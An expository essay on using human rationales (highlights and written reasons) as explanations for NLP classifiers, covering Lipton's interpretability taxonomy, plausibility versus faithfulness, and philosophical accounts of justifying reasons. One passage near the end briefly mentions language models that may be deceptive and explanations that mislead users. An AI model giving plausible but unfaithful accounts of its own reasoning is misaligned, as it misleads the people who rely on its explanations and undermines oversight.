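# Human rationales as explanations in NLP: Lipton's critique of interpretability and human attention as justification

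## What is a human rationale, and why is it used as an explanation?

In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, a human rationale is the words a person marks, or the reason a person writes, to support a label given to a text. Researchers have collected rationales since 2007, at first to help programs learn from fewer examples. Later they also began to use rationales to judge programs' explanations of their own output, and this later use is the contested one.

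*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of datasets of human explanations, includes a one-line film review labelled *negative*. The reviewer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses "to waste any more words on it". Someone asked to justify the label might mark only "extraordinarily horrendous". Words or sentences marked in this way are called a *highlight*. A more thorough person would also mark the remark about wasting words, because a reader could guess the label from that alone. The label could also be justified with a written reason, such as "The reviewer thinks the film is too bad to be worth discussing." Unlike highlights, written reasons can include knowledge that the text lacks. For example, one annotator explained why a dog running on a track contradicts a dog running around his yard by writing, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

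Text classification is the task of sorting texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative. Annotators supply the correct labels. They may be crowdworkers, students, specialists or, quite often, the researchers themselves. A program called a classifier learns from the labelled texts and then labels new ones. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and nobody can tell why one labelled a particular review negative by inspecting the millions of numbers inside it.

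Two sorts of score attach to words on the machine's side. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its representation, and then combines these representations. *Machine attention* is the set of weights it uses to combine them. In a worked diagram by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, the input is "I hate this movie" and "hate" gets a weight of 0.375. A *feature attribution* is a score for each input word, computed after the prediction, of how much that word contributed to it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a row of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, one for each of the $n$ words, and describes several ways to get them:

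- delete or mask a word and measure how far the output moves;
- compute the gradient, meaning how steeply the output responds to a small change in the word's representation;
- fit a simple model that imitates the network on texts close to this one, as the method LIME does;
- average the word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

People have also read attention weights as attributions. But a network has usually mixed each word's representation with those of its neighbours before it applies the weights, so a high weight on "hate" need not mean that the model relies heavily on that word. Still, if someone highlights the high-scoring words, the result looks very much like an annotator's highlighting. A *model rationale* is the part of the input that someone presents as the basis of a model's prediction.

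### From teaching aid to yardstick

The practice began as a way to avoid wasting annotators' work. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) starts from the observation that an annotator reads a whole review and works out what the reviewer thought, but records only one word, "positive" or "negative". The learning program then has to work out from many such labels which of the thousands of words in the collection mattered. The paper proposes asking the annotator instead, who has just read the review.

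They took 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive, and one of the three authors marked passages in 1,800 of them, about eight or nine per review. "The romance was enchanting" supported a positive label and "don't go see this movie" a negative one. For each marked passage they made a copy of the review with the passage deleted, and told the classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original. If $x$ stands for a positive review, $v$ for the copy and $w$ for the classifier's word weights, the requirement is

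$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the gap they wanted (the training procedure tolerates some violations, at a price). Accuracy went up. Nobody was explaining a model here. The classifier produced labels, and the rationales had done their work once training ended.

The word then changed owner. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used "rationale" for text that a model selects, and they gave it two requirements: it must be short, and it must suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their system has two neural networks. One, the generator, picks words out of the input; the other, the encoder, predicts from those words alone. For a beer review that gave five stars for appearance, the rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The two networks train together to keep this cost low:

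$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ is the reviewer's true rating, and $z$ is a string of ones and zeros marking which words the generator picked. The squared term grows when the encoder predicts a wrong rating from the picked words. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes each picked word, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes each switch between picked and unpicked words, which encourages the generator to pick phrases.

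That formula uses no human rationales, a contrast with the 2007 approach that Lei and colleagues emphasize. They used human annotations of the text only for evaluation. About 1,000 of the reviews had labels saying which aspect of the beer each sentence discussed. Of the words the system picked for appearance, 96% fell inside sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention. This is good evidence that the system picked words from the right part of the review, but weaker evidence about the reasons for the rating, since the labels record only topics and no annotator had marked which words justified the rating.

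Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trace the borrowed term "rationale" to the 2007 annotation work. They argue for "highlight" instead, because "rationale" credits a model with human intent that it may not have. Both words are still in use, sometimes in the same paper.

*ERASER*, by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (preprint 2019, published 2020), introduced a benchmark for comparing model rationales with human ones. It gathers seven datasets with human rationales, including the film reviews with marked passages. The texts range from sentence pairs about 16 words long to reports of medical trials that average nearly 5,000 words. A model has to give both a label and a rationale. One family of scores measures how well its rationale agrees with the human one, and another tests whether the model needed the words it picked. The second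 family adapts the 2007 method of deleting a passage and measuring the classifier's confidence, but deletes the passage the model selected.

The 2007 guidelines told annotators that they didn't need to mark everything. That is sensible if the highlights are hints for a learner, but if they serve as an answer key, a model loses points for finding good evidence that the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for new, complete highlights on part of the film-review data and on some of the other test sets.

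### Three uses and one inference

Indira Sen, Samory and colleagues, in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, separate three uses of human rationales:

| Use | What the human rationale does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Steers a classifier towards relevant words; the output is still a label | The 2007 film reviews |
| Spans to be predicted | Serves as the output itself | A 2021 competition task in which systems had to find the toxic passages in a text |
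| Ground truth for explanations | Serves as the answer key against which researchers score a model's rationale | ERASER |

These uses require quite different things of a rationale. A rationale used as a training signal only has to improve the model, and careless annotation at worst lowers the model's accuracy somewhat. In the toxic-passages task, the marked span is more or less correct by definition, because the task is to find what people mark. A rationale used as ground truth for an explanation has to be correct, but it is much less obvious what it has to be correct about.

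This third use rests roughly on the idea that people can supply correct reasons as well as correct labels. NLP already counts a prediction as right when it matches the human label, so on this view an explanation should count as right when it matches the human reasons. Sen and colleagues call this assumption intuitive, but they spend most of their paper on its complications.

Annotation times give some support to treating rationales as an annotator's reasons. When Zaidan and colleagues timed their annotators, three out of four took only about twice as long to label a review with rationales as without, although they were marking several passages per review. Doing both tasks together was also quicker than doing them separately. The proposed explanation is that an annotator can't label a review without finding some reasons along the way, so marking them is mostly clerical work. If that is right,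 the reasons come from the same reading as the label, and it would be odd to trust the label but dismiss the reasons.

But annotators have never seen the classifier, so although they can judge whether a review is negative, they can't say why the classifier called it negative. The inference holds if "correct reason" means a good reason for the label, but fails if it means the model's reason for giving that label.

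### Plausible and faithful explanations

NLP has standard terms for this difference. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Researchers who call a model "interpretable" may mean either of these or something else. Zachary Lipton had already argued in 2016 that the word covers several distinct ideas.

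An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a classifier has learned to label a film review negative whenever it contains question marks. This would be a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the label is right. Herrewijnen and colleagues planted this one in a set of film reviews to test whether models would learn it. Now suppose a second network, trained on reasons that people wrote, generates the explanation that the reviewer found the acting wooden and the plot dull. Readers would find this plausible because a person would give the same reasons, but the classifier based its label on the question marks. Jacovi and Goldberg use this type of explanation-writing network as an example. They warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false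 account of how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

The problem can arise even in a design like the beer-review system, where the encoder sees only the selected words. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. A selecting network trained to imitate human rationales could settle on a label because of the word "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", the word a person would mark, having learned only that this word leads the encoder to the same label. The highlight would leave out "Iran", the word that determined the label, but would still be faithful by the usual standard because the encoder read nothing else.

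Overlap with human rationales measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that agreement with people does not establish that the model relied on the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because if people already understood the model well enough to check an explanation of it, nobody would need the explanation.

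### Marking words and looking at them

Human rationales are also called *human attention*, a name that invites comparison with machine attention and causes much confusion. The phrase refers to where a person focuses while judging a text. Studies record this by asking people to highlight words or by tracking their eyes. Zaidan and colleagues already suggested eye tracking as a way to collect rationales passively, apparently assuming that the two methods would yield similar results.

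The words people look at longest while reading only partly match the words annotators mark as a rationale. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used webcams to record 196 people reading short passages in English, Spanish or German to find the answer to a question. For each word, they divided the total time a reader looked at it, including return visits, by the reader's total for the passage, then averaged the results over readers. They tested whether words that annotators had marked as the answer drew more of this time than the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every marked word outranks every unmarked one, gaze scored around 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German. Webcams are less precise than laboratory trackers, which may have lowered the scores. The marked words were also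 answers to questions, which are narrower than the grounds for calling a film bad.

Reading time also partly reflects difficulty, since in all three languages people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly. A reader may linger on a word because it is decisive or because the sentence is hard to follow. An annotator who highlights words, by contrast, is deliberately stating that they support the label, and she can leave out words that only slowed her down.

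### What the mark is evidence of

Annotators highlight text deliberately, but their highlights do not necessarily record how they reached a decision. Zaidan and colleagues describe rationales as passages that "significantly influenced" the annotator's judgment, but their instructions asked annotators to argue for the label. Annotators were to mark words that "would tell someone to see the movie", and enough of them to give "convincing support" for the label. The author who marked the 1,800 reviews was also supporting labels that the dataset already supplied.

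A year later, Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, assumed a connection between highlights and reasons. In their model, the annotator knows the ideal classifier's true parameters and chooses rationales based on them, with some randomness, so every highlight is a hint about those parameters. This is a reasonable way to extract information from highlights, but it does not show what real annotators know or what they are doing when they highlight text.

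When a person marks "extraordinarily horrendous" in a review, is that evidence about what makes the review negative, how the person reached that judgment, or anything a classifier does when it gives the same label?

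## What did Lipton argue about interpretability?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine-learning papers routinely call models interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition and nobody had bothered to write it down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After comparing what researchers wanted from interpretability with what their papers offered, he concluded that the second was true. He wrote the paper for a workshop, and a revised version appeared in the magazine *ACM Queue* (2018).

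Lipton writes about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. He was originally interested in the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

### What people want from an interpretable model

Scoring a classifier takes only its predictions and the correct labels. Lipton infers that if people see a good score and still ask for an interpretation, they must want something the score doesn't measure. For example, a company that automates hiring wants productive employees, but it also needs decisions that are ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

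Lipton's best example is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It estimated a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, and it predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A test on other patients from the same records would have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients might get less of the treatment that had kept them alive, which would make the predictions wrong.

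Lipton discusses this case under *transferability*, one of five aims he finds in the literature. People want a model to keep working when conditions change, including when its own use changes them. Sometimes people cause the change deliberately. For example, a borrower can improve a credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

Many authors say they want *trust*, a term Lipton finds hardly clearer than interpretability. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score is enough and no interpretation is needed. Trust might also mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control to it. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does no harm if the model errs only where people also err, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, someone should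 keep watching it.

The other three aims are more specific. Researchers who hope for *causality* want to learn about the world from a model's associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer. But training rewards any association that reduces error, whether or not it is causal. *Informativeness* matters when a person makes the decision and the model only advises. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference alone doesn't help her much. Finally, people want *fair and ethical decisions*. Courts already used predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and a model's accuracy gives little assurance that its predictions don't discriminate by race.

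An explanation can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. For example, a diagnosis program that retrieves similar past cases may inform a doctor without revealing anything about how it works, so the doctor still would not know whether to expect the asthma problem.

### Three forms of transparency

Lipton sorts the properties that people call interpretability into two groups. The first is *transparency*, which means understanding how the model works as a whole, how its parts work, or how its training works.

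A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with only a few weights is simulatable. "Reasonable" has no exact definition, but the limits of human capacity restrict how much it can vary. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A rule list can be too long to work through, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a deep decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of questions.

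Lipton also notes an ambiguity about whether the model or the calculation behind a prediction has to be small. A balanced decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions before each answer has about a million end points. A person could check one prediction but couldn't keep the whole tree in mind. The linear film-review classifier of 2007 is a milder case, because it learned from thousands of different words but each prediction depends only on the words in that review.

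A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. One node of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might stand for how strongly a feature is associated with the label. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable. Lipton warns that weights can mislead even when the inputs make sense. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Without those inputs, vaccination can appear to increase the risk, because people at high risk of flu are more likely to get vaccinated. Similarly, the weight of a word in a text classifier depends on the other words in the model.

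*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, which gives some confidence to a company that retrains its model automatically. Deep learning has no such guarantee. Its training methods work well, but "we don't understand how they work", Lipton writes. This form of transparency is the least relevant to someone who wants to know why a model labeled a film review negative, since a proof of convergence doesn't explain individual predictions.

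### Four forms of post hoc explanation

The second group is *post hoc explanations*, which give information drawn from a model after training but need not show how it works. They are attractive because developers can keep an opaque model without losing accuracy. Lipton describes four common forms.

A *text explanation* puts a model's decision into words. Samantha Krening and colleagues proposed a system in which one model chose actions and a second described the strategy behind them. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its output could be plausible without being faithful to the first model's decisions. Researchers use human rationales in a similar way when they train a model to reproduce them.

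*Visualization* shows what a network has learned. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture step by step so that chosen nodes inside an image classifier responded more strongly. Dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals. The result is a clue to what the network learned, but it is hard to say what would make it correct or incorrect. In 2018 Lipton argued that this problem applied to both textual and visual explanations. Researchers discussed their form and appeal but had no rigorous standard of correctness, and some avoided the issue by asking people which explanation they preferred.

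*Local explanations*, which include most feature attributions for words, describe what the model depends on near a single input. For images the usual example is a saliency map, which marks the regions where a small change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He also criticizes LIME, which approximates the network with a simpler model. Its advantage is that it works on models without a gradient, but people mostly use it on networks that have one, and he doesn't see what it offers there beyond a noisy estimate of that gradient. The result also depends on how the user divides the image into patches, and without a defined objective nobody can say which division is correct. The same problem arises with text, where the user has to choose between words, phrases and sentences.

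*Explanation by example* points to the cases that the network represents most similarly to the current one. A program might call a tumour malignant because it resembles certain other tumours, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. Lipton raises no particular objection to this form, but an obvious one is that cases resemble each other in many ways at once. A classifier that relied on question marks might retrieve other reviews full of question marks, and a reader would probably notice only that they were all scathing.

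### People, and what they mark

Some researchers had argued that people are interpretable because they can explain what they do. Lipton answers that people have none of the three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through the calculations in an annotator's brain, say what each part contributes, or prove what she will learn from the next thousand reviews. If people are interpretable at all, they are interpretable only in the post hoc sense. He adds that people may use one process to make decisions and another to explain them.

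Lipton offers that as a possibility and cites no experiments. His evidence comes from hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had shown that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, defended human explanations against people who considered them worthless. Every speaker at the conference he was addressing could explain why they had submitted a paper and describe the chain of events they expected to lead from it to a trip to California. People who deny that humans can explain their actions still ask each other for explanations. He wrote that dismissing the whole practice "tramples on common sense". In his view, these explanations draw on a robust knowledge of how society and the physical world work. Human decision-makers are complicated inside, but they are fairly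 good at explaining what in the world their decisions depend on. A linear model can't provide that kind of explanation, despite its simplicity.

Lipton does not discuss rationale annotation, but under his categories a rationale can only be a post hoc explanation of the annotator's decision. When an annotator marks "extraordinarily horrendous" as her reason for a label, the mark does not show how her brain produced that label. The term "post hoc" applies even if annotators find their reasons while they read, as Zaidan and colleagues' timings suggest. Lipton's distinction depends on whether an explanation exposes the mechanism, and a reason found during reading exposes it no better than one given later.

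The annotator's highlight does not fit Lipton's taxonomy when it is taken as an explanation of a classifier. Lipton defines post hoc explanations as containing information extracted from a model, and the annotator had no model to extract it from. Researchers who score a model's highlight against hers are therefore usually comparing post hoc accounts of two different decision-makers, and neither decision-maker becomes transparent however closely the accounts agree. The comparison may still be useful, because the annotator knows that "horrendous" condemns a film and that a question mark doesn't. Lipton credits people with this sort of knowledge and denies it to linear models.

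### What Lipton concluded

Lipton argued that linear models are not more interpretable than deep networks in every sense. They have better algorithmic transparency, but they are no longer simulatable when they have very many inputs, or decomposable when the inputs are heavily engineered. In earlier work on hospital data, Lipton and two colleagues had found that linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with such engineering. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs, which are more meaningful to a reader. They also learn rich representations that some post hoc methods can use.

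Lipton's general rule is that any claim about interpretability should define the term. If a model has some form of transparency, its developers can show this directly. If they offer post hoc explanations, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. Measuring how well a model's highlights match human highlights does not yet meet that standard, because the developers must still state what the match is supposed to achieve.

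Lipton doesn't think transparency is always worth a loss of accuracy. Developers might win over doctors in the short term by offering them simple models, but this could hold back the longer-term goal of better health care. He advises developers to make sure that the demand for transparency is more than an institutional bias against new methods before they give up accuracy.

Lipton is equally wary of post hoc explanations that developers optimize to satisfy subjective demands. Developers may, deliberately or not, end up with a system whose explanations are plausible but misleading, like those of the admissions officer who praises "leadership". Human rationales make this easier, because developers can measure plausibility as overlap with the rationales and then optimize for it.

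The 2016 text also contains an argument about *contestability* that Lipton mostly dropped from the 2018 revision. European Union rules had proposed a right to explanation for people affected by automated decisions, and had suggested that people should be able to contest those decisions. Lipton reasoned that an explanation helps with this only if it gives clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offers a way to challenge them and change the decision if they are false. He found that little published work addressed the idea. The revision keeps only an everyday example, in which a rejected loan applicant disputes a flawed premise.

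Highlights do badly by this standard because marked words in a loan application give the applicant no claim to refute. The applicant could refute a written reason such as "the applicant missed three payments last year" if it were false, but that would only help if the decision depended on it.

### Should the word be kept?

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, shares much of this diagnosis and goes further. She argues that without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as small size, defines it correctly. She would rather discuss what people usually want from interpretability, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions. If they treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem itself, they overlook other ways to achieve these ends. For instance, an auditor could compare a lender's error rates across ethnic groups without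 explaining a single decision.

Krishnan's position is closer to Lipton's than her title suggests. Lipton also starts from the aims of interpretability, and in 2017 he complained that the field had "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". They differ mainly over whether the vocabulary is worth repairing, and even there Krishnan is cautious. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes her as saying that she makes no decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

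Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan's claim that the causal process in a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations", which matters more for human rationales. Someone who asks a person why she gave an answer wants her reasons, not a list of which neurons fired. If Krishnan is right, even a fully transparent classifier would not supply a reason to think the label is correct, which is what an annotator tries to give. Lipton's two groups, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?", have no obvious place for such a reason, and this is a gap in the taxonomy, at least for anyone who wants to apply it to rationales.

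Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) locate the confusion elsewhere in *What is Interpretability?*, arguing that neural networks are already explainable. On one standard philosophical account, to explain an event is to deduce it from a law together with particular facts, and anyone can deduce a network's output from its function and its input. Replacing one law with a hundred that jointly entail it makes the deduction longer but leaves it valid. The added complexity reduces understanding, which depends on who is asking for the explanation. They therefore define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one.

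They give a small example. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, $h(x) = |x|$. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use $f(x) = x$ instead, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. That is a *local* interpretation. Others are *approximate*: they replace the network's function $f$ with an easier function $g$ and accept some error, which one can measure by

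$$\int_X (f(x) - g(x))^2 \, dx.$$

LIME's explanations are local and approximate. Decision trees can copy a network to any desired accuracy, but the accurate copies tend to be very large, which removes much of the gain in understanding.

This definition is tighter than Lipton's, and it clearly excludes human rationales. An interpretation has to start from an explanation of the network's output, and someone has to show how the new explanation relates to the old one. An annotator's highlight isn't derived from such an explanation, however easy it is to understand. The definition's weak point is the phrase "more understandable". Erasmus and colleagues accept that this depends partly on the user's psychology, and they leave the question of what makes explanations understandable to other research. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether an interpretation has succeeded, which is roughly the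 problem Lipton started with.

### Are post hoc explanations worth having?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post-hoc explanations, the second half of Lipton's taxonomy, when the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because a completely faithful explanation of a model would equal the model, and then nobody would need the original. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "The score for *negative* fell by half when we deleted 'horrendous'" may be exactly true of a classifier, although it leaves out almost everything else about it.

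Rudin's other arguments are stronger. A model built to explain another model can reproduce its predictions while using different variables. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through correlated inputs such as age and criminal history. She proposes calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

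She also shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one picture, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Such a map shows which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them. Text highlights have the same problem. Suppose the pneumonia model took doctors' notes as input, and its highlights and a physician's both marked the word "asthma". The highlights would match perfectly, even though the word raised the physician's estimate of the risk and lowered the model's.

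Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can read in the first place. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from a Florida county, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. It also has all three of Lipton's forms of transparency, because people can apply it in seconds, each rule has a plain meaning, and the training algorithm finds a provably optimal list. The list is interpretable because it is short, which fits Lipton's view that no family of models is interpretable as such.

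Such a model doesn't meet all five of Lipton's aims. The rules don't explain why young men get arrested, and a short rule can rest on a spurious correlation as easily as a long one. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features. Each word in a film review has meaning, but the words express much of the reviewer's opinion only in combination.

Other philosophers defend explanations that are not fully faithful. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that it is broadly right to prioritize understandable explanations over complete ones when the network is inscrutable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations can justify real understanding in science if researchers define their limits and verify that they are reliable. This condition is close to Lipton's demand for an objective and evidence. A human rationale does not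 meet it as an explanation of a model until someone has tested the model.

### The taxonomy and language models

Ten years later, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) still uses Lipton's main division, separating post hoc analysis from designs with built-in transparency. It counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. Models that were transparent by design used to be too weak for complex language tasks, but the survey describes newer ones that remain competitive.

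By that test, the words picked out in Lei and colleagues' beer-review system are intrinsic, although the generator's reasons for picking them stay hidden. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the sort of qualified claim that Lipton asked for. It defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions about what contributed to an output, and does not claim that people can understand the whole model. The guarantee requires developers to report how much of the prediction the explanation fails to cover. It also requires them to check that the human-readable name of an internal variable is accurate, since a variable called "negative sentiment" might have the predicted effect on the output and still encode something else.

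Lipton's criterion of decomposability requires each part of a model to have an intuitive explanation, which takes the parts for granted. It has since become less clear what the parts are. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss the attempt to explain networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. The obvious parts, such as single neurons, often have no clear function of their own, so researchers look for other units, and the units they find depend on their choices. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network, and suggest choosing the division that best serves the purpose.

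Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's names for the three forms of transparency, but applies "algorithmic transparency" to the process from input to output, where he meant training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "interpretability" for how a model works and "explainability" for why it produced a given output, and links explainability to contestability. Williams and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Some authors now propose standards instead of more definitions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family meets all three criteria, and machine attention fails all of them.

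Lipton's remark in the 2018 revision of his paper that "today's predictive models are not capable of reasoning at all" is out of date. It was a fair description of the image classifier in his next example, which might label every orange object a basketball because the only orange objects in its training data were basketballs. Language models now reason, often at length and in writing before they answer, though the written reasoning may not explain the answer.

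Language models also change what a text explanation can be. In Krening and colleagues' system, a second model produced the explanations. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model under study explain itself in conversation, tracking what the user knows and adjusting to it as a teacher would. They accept that such a conversation may miss important behaviour, and they recommend inspecting the internals of any model that might be deceptive. For cooperative models, they would judge the explanation by how well the user comes to understand the model. That is a better target than approval, but it may be hard to tell whether a user understands the model or only feels that she does.

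## What counts as a justification for a decision?

People who ask why a film review was labeled *positive* may want a reason to think the label is correct, the reason the annotator acted on, or the cause of the annotator's choice. Lipton's taxonomy has no obvious place for the first of these. The same answer often serves for all three, so people rarely have to say which they mean.

Philosophers have distinguished between kinds of reasons mainly in the case of actions. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action*, Alvarez and Way (2024) use the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it, and a finance minister may introduce it for that reason. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity still favours the tax, but it isn't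 why she acted. A consideration that favours an action is a *justifying* reason (philosophers often say "normative"), and the consideration someone acts on is their *motivating* reason.

The cause of a decision can differ from both its justification and the motivating reason behind it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so his supposed justification fails. His motivating reason is her alleged infidelity, since he is thinking about her at the time and not about his own beliefs. But the fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing. Alvarez and Way call a fact of this kind an explanatory reason. For a classifier, *causal reason*, or simply cause, is the plainer term.

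Their entry is about actions, and a label is a judgement, but the distinction carries over. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to the philosophical literature on reasons for belief, describes Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. An ordinary text classifier is in much the same position, since it doesn't take anything to count in favour of a label. "The model's reason" then has to mean either a cause or a justification that someone else supplies. (Language models that write out reasons before they answer are a harder case.)

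People can have complete information about what caused a decision and still lack the answer they wanted. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell the story of Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's 10 layers and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch her data pass through them to produce the score. She still can't tell whether the problem was her income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. If it was the French film, she would presumably also want to know what that has to do with repaying a mortgage. According to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), people who ask "why?" in such cases also want "a justification in terms of reasons".

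### An exclamation mark

Suppose an annotator labels the review "Slow to start, but moving and funny by the end!" positive and highlights "moving and funny". A classifier also labels it positive, but it has learned to associate exclamation marks with positive reviews. It gives the full review a 92% probability of being positive. That probability falls to 90% without "moving and funny" and to 35% without the exclamation mark.

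The annotator's highlight gives a justifying reason but no information about the classifier. Calling a film moving and funny is praise, and any reader can check that the review calls it that. The highlighted words are probably her motivating reason too, although people can be wrong about their own motives.

A deletion-based feature attribution gives the exclamation mark a score of 57 points and "moving and funny" a score of 2. This explains the cause of the decision fairly well, but it doesn't justify the decision, because a negative review such as "What a waste of two hours!" can also contain an exclamation mark.

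The highlight depends on how the developers produce it. If they highlight whatever has the highest attribution score, they get the exclamation mark, which correctly explains the prediction but does not justify it. If they train a second network to imitate human rationales, they will probably get "moving and funny", which is a good justification but a false explanation if they present it as the basis of the classifier's prediction. Scoring both highlights against the annotator's would give the false explanation full marks and the true one zero.

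| | Makes the label correct? | The decider's own reason? | Caused the model's label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's highlight: "moving and funny" | Yes | Probably, for the annotator | No |
| Model's highlight, imitating people: "moving and funny" | Yes | No | Hardly at all |
| Model's highlight, from attribution scores: "!" | No | No | Yes |
| Feature attribution: "!" 57, "moving and funny" 2 | No | No | Yes, as far as deletion can show |

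Even the good justification is incomplete, because "slow to start" counts against the label. Alvarez and Way illustrate the same point with the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humor is a reason to tell the joke and the embarrassment is a reason not to, so whether to tell it depends on which reason outweighs the other. Annotators usually mark only the words that support the label they chose, so their highlights leave out this weighing. In this review, the words "but" and "by the end" express much of the weighing, and few annotators would mark them.

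Deletion can also miss words that matter. If either the exclamation mark or "moving and funny" is enough for another classifier to assign its label, deleting one of them changes nothing, so both score near zero even though together they determine the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates this redundancy with a table that would stand on either its four corner legs or a fifth leg in the middle. Attribution methods that average over many combinations of words handle such cases better.

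### The right words, used wrongly

The classifier's decision might seem justified if it relied on "moving and funny" instead. The philosophy of belief has a close parallel. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who have both followed a trial carefully and have good evidence that the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Both have a justification available, but only Miss Knowit's belief is justified. Similarly, the classifier has "moving and funny" available as a justification but relies on the exclamation mark.

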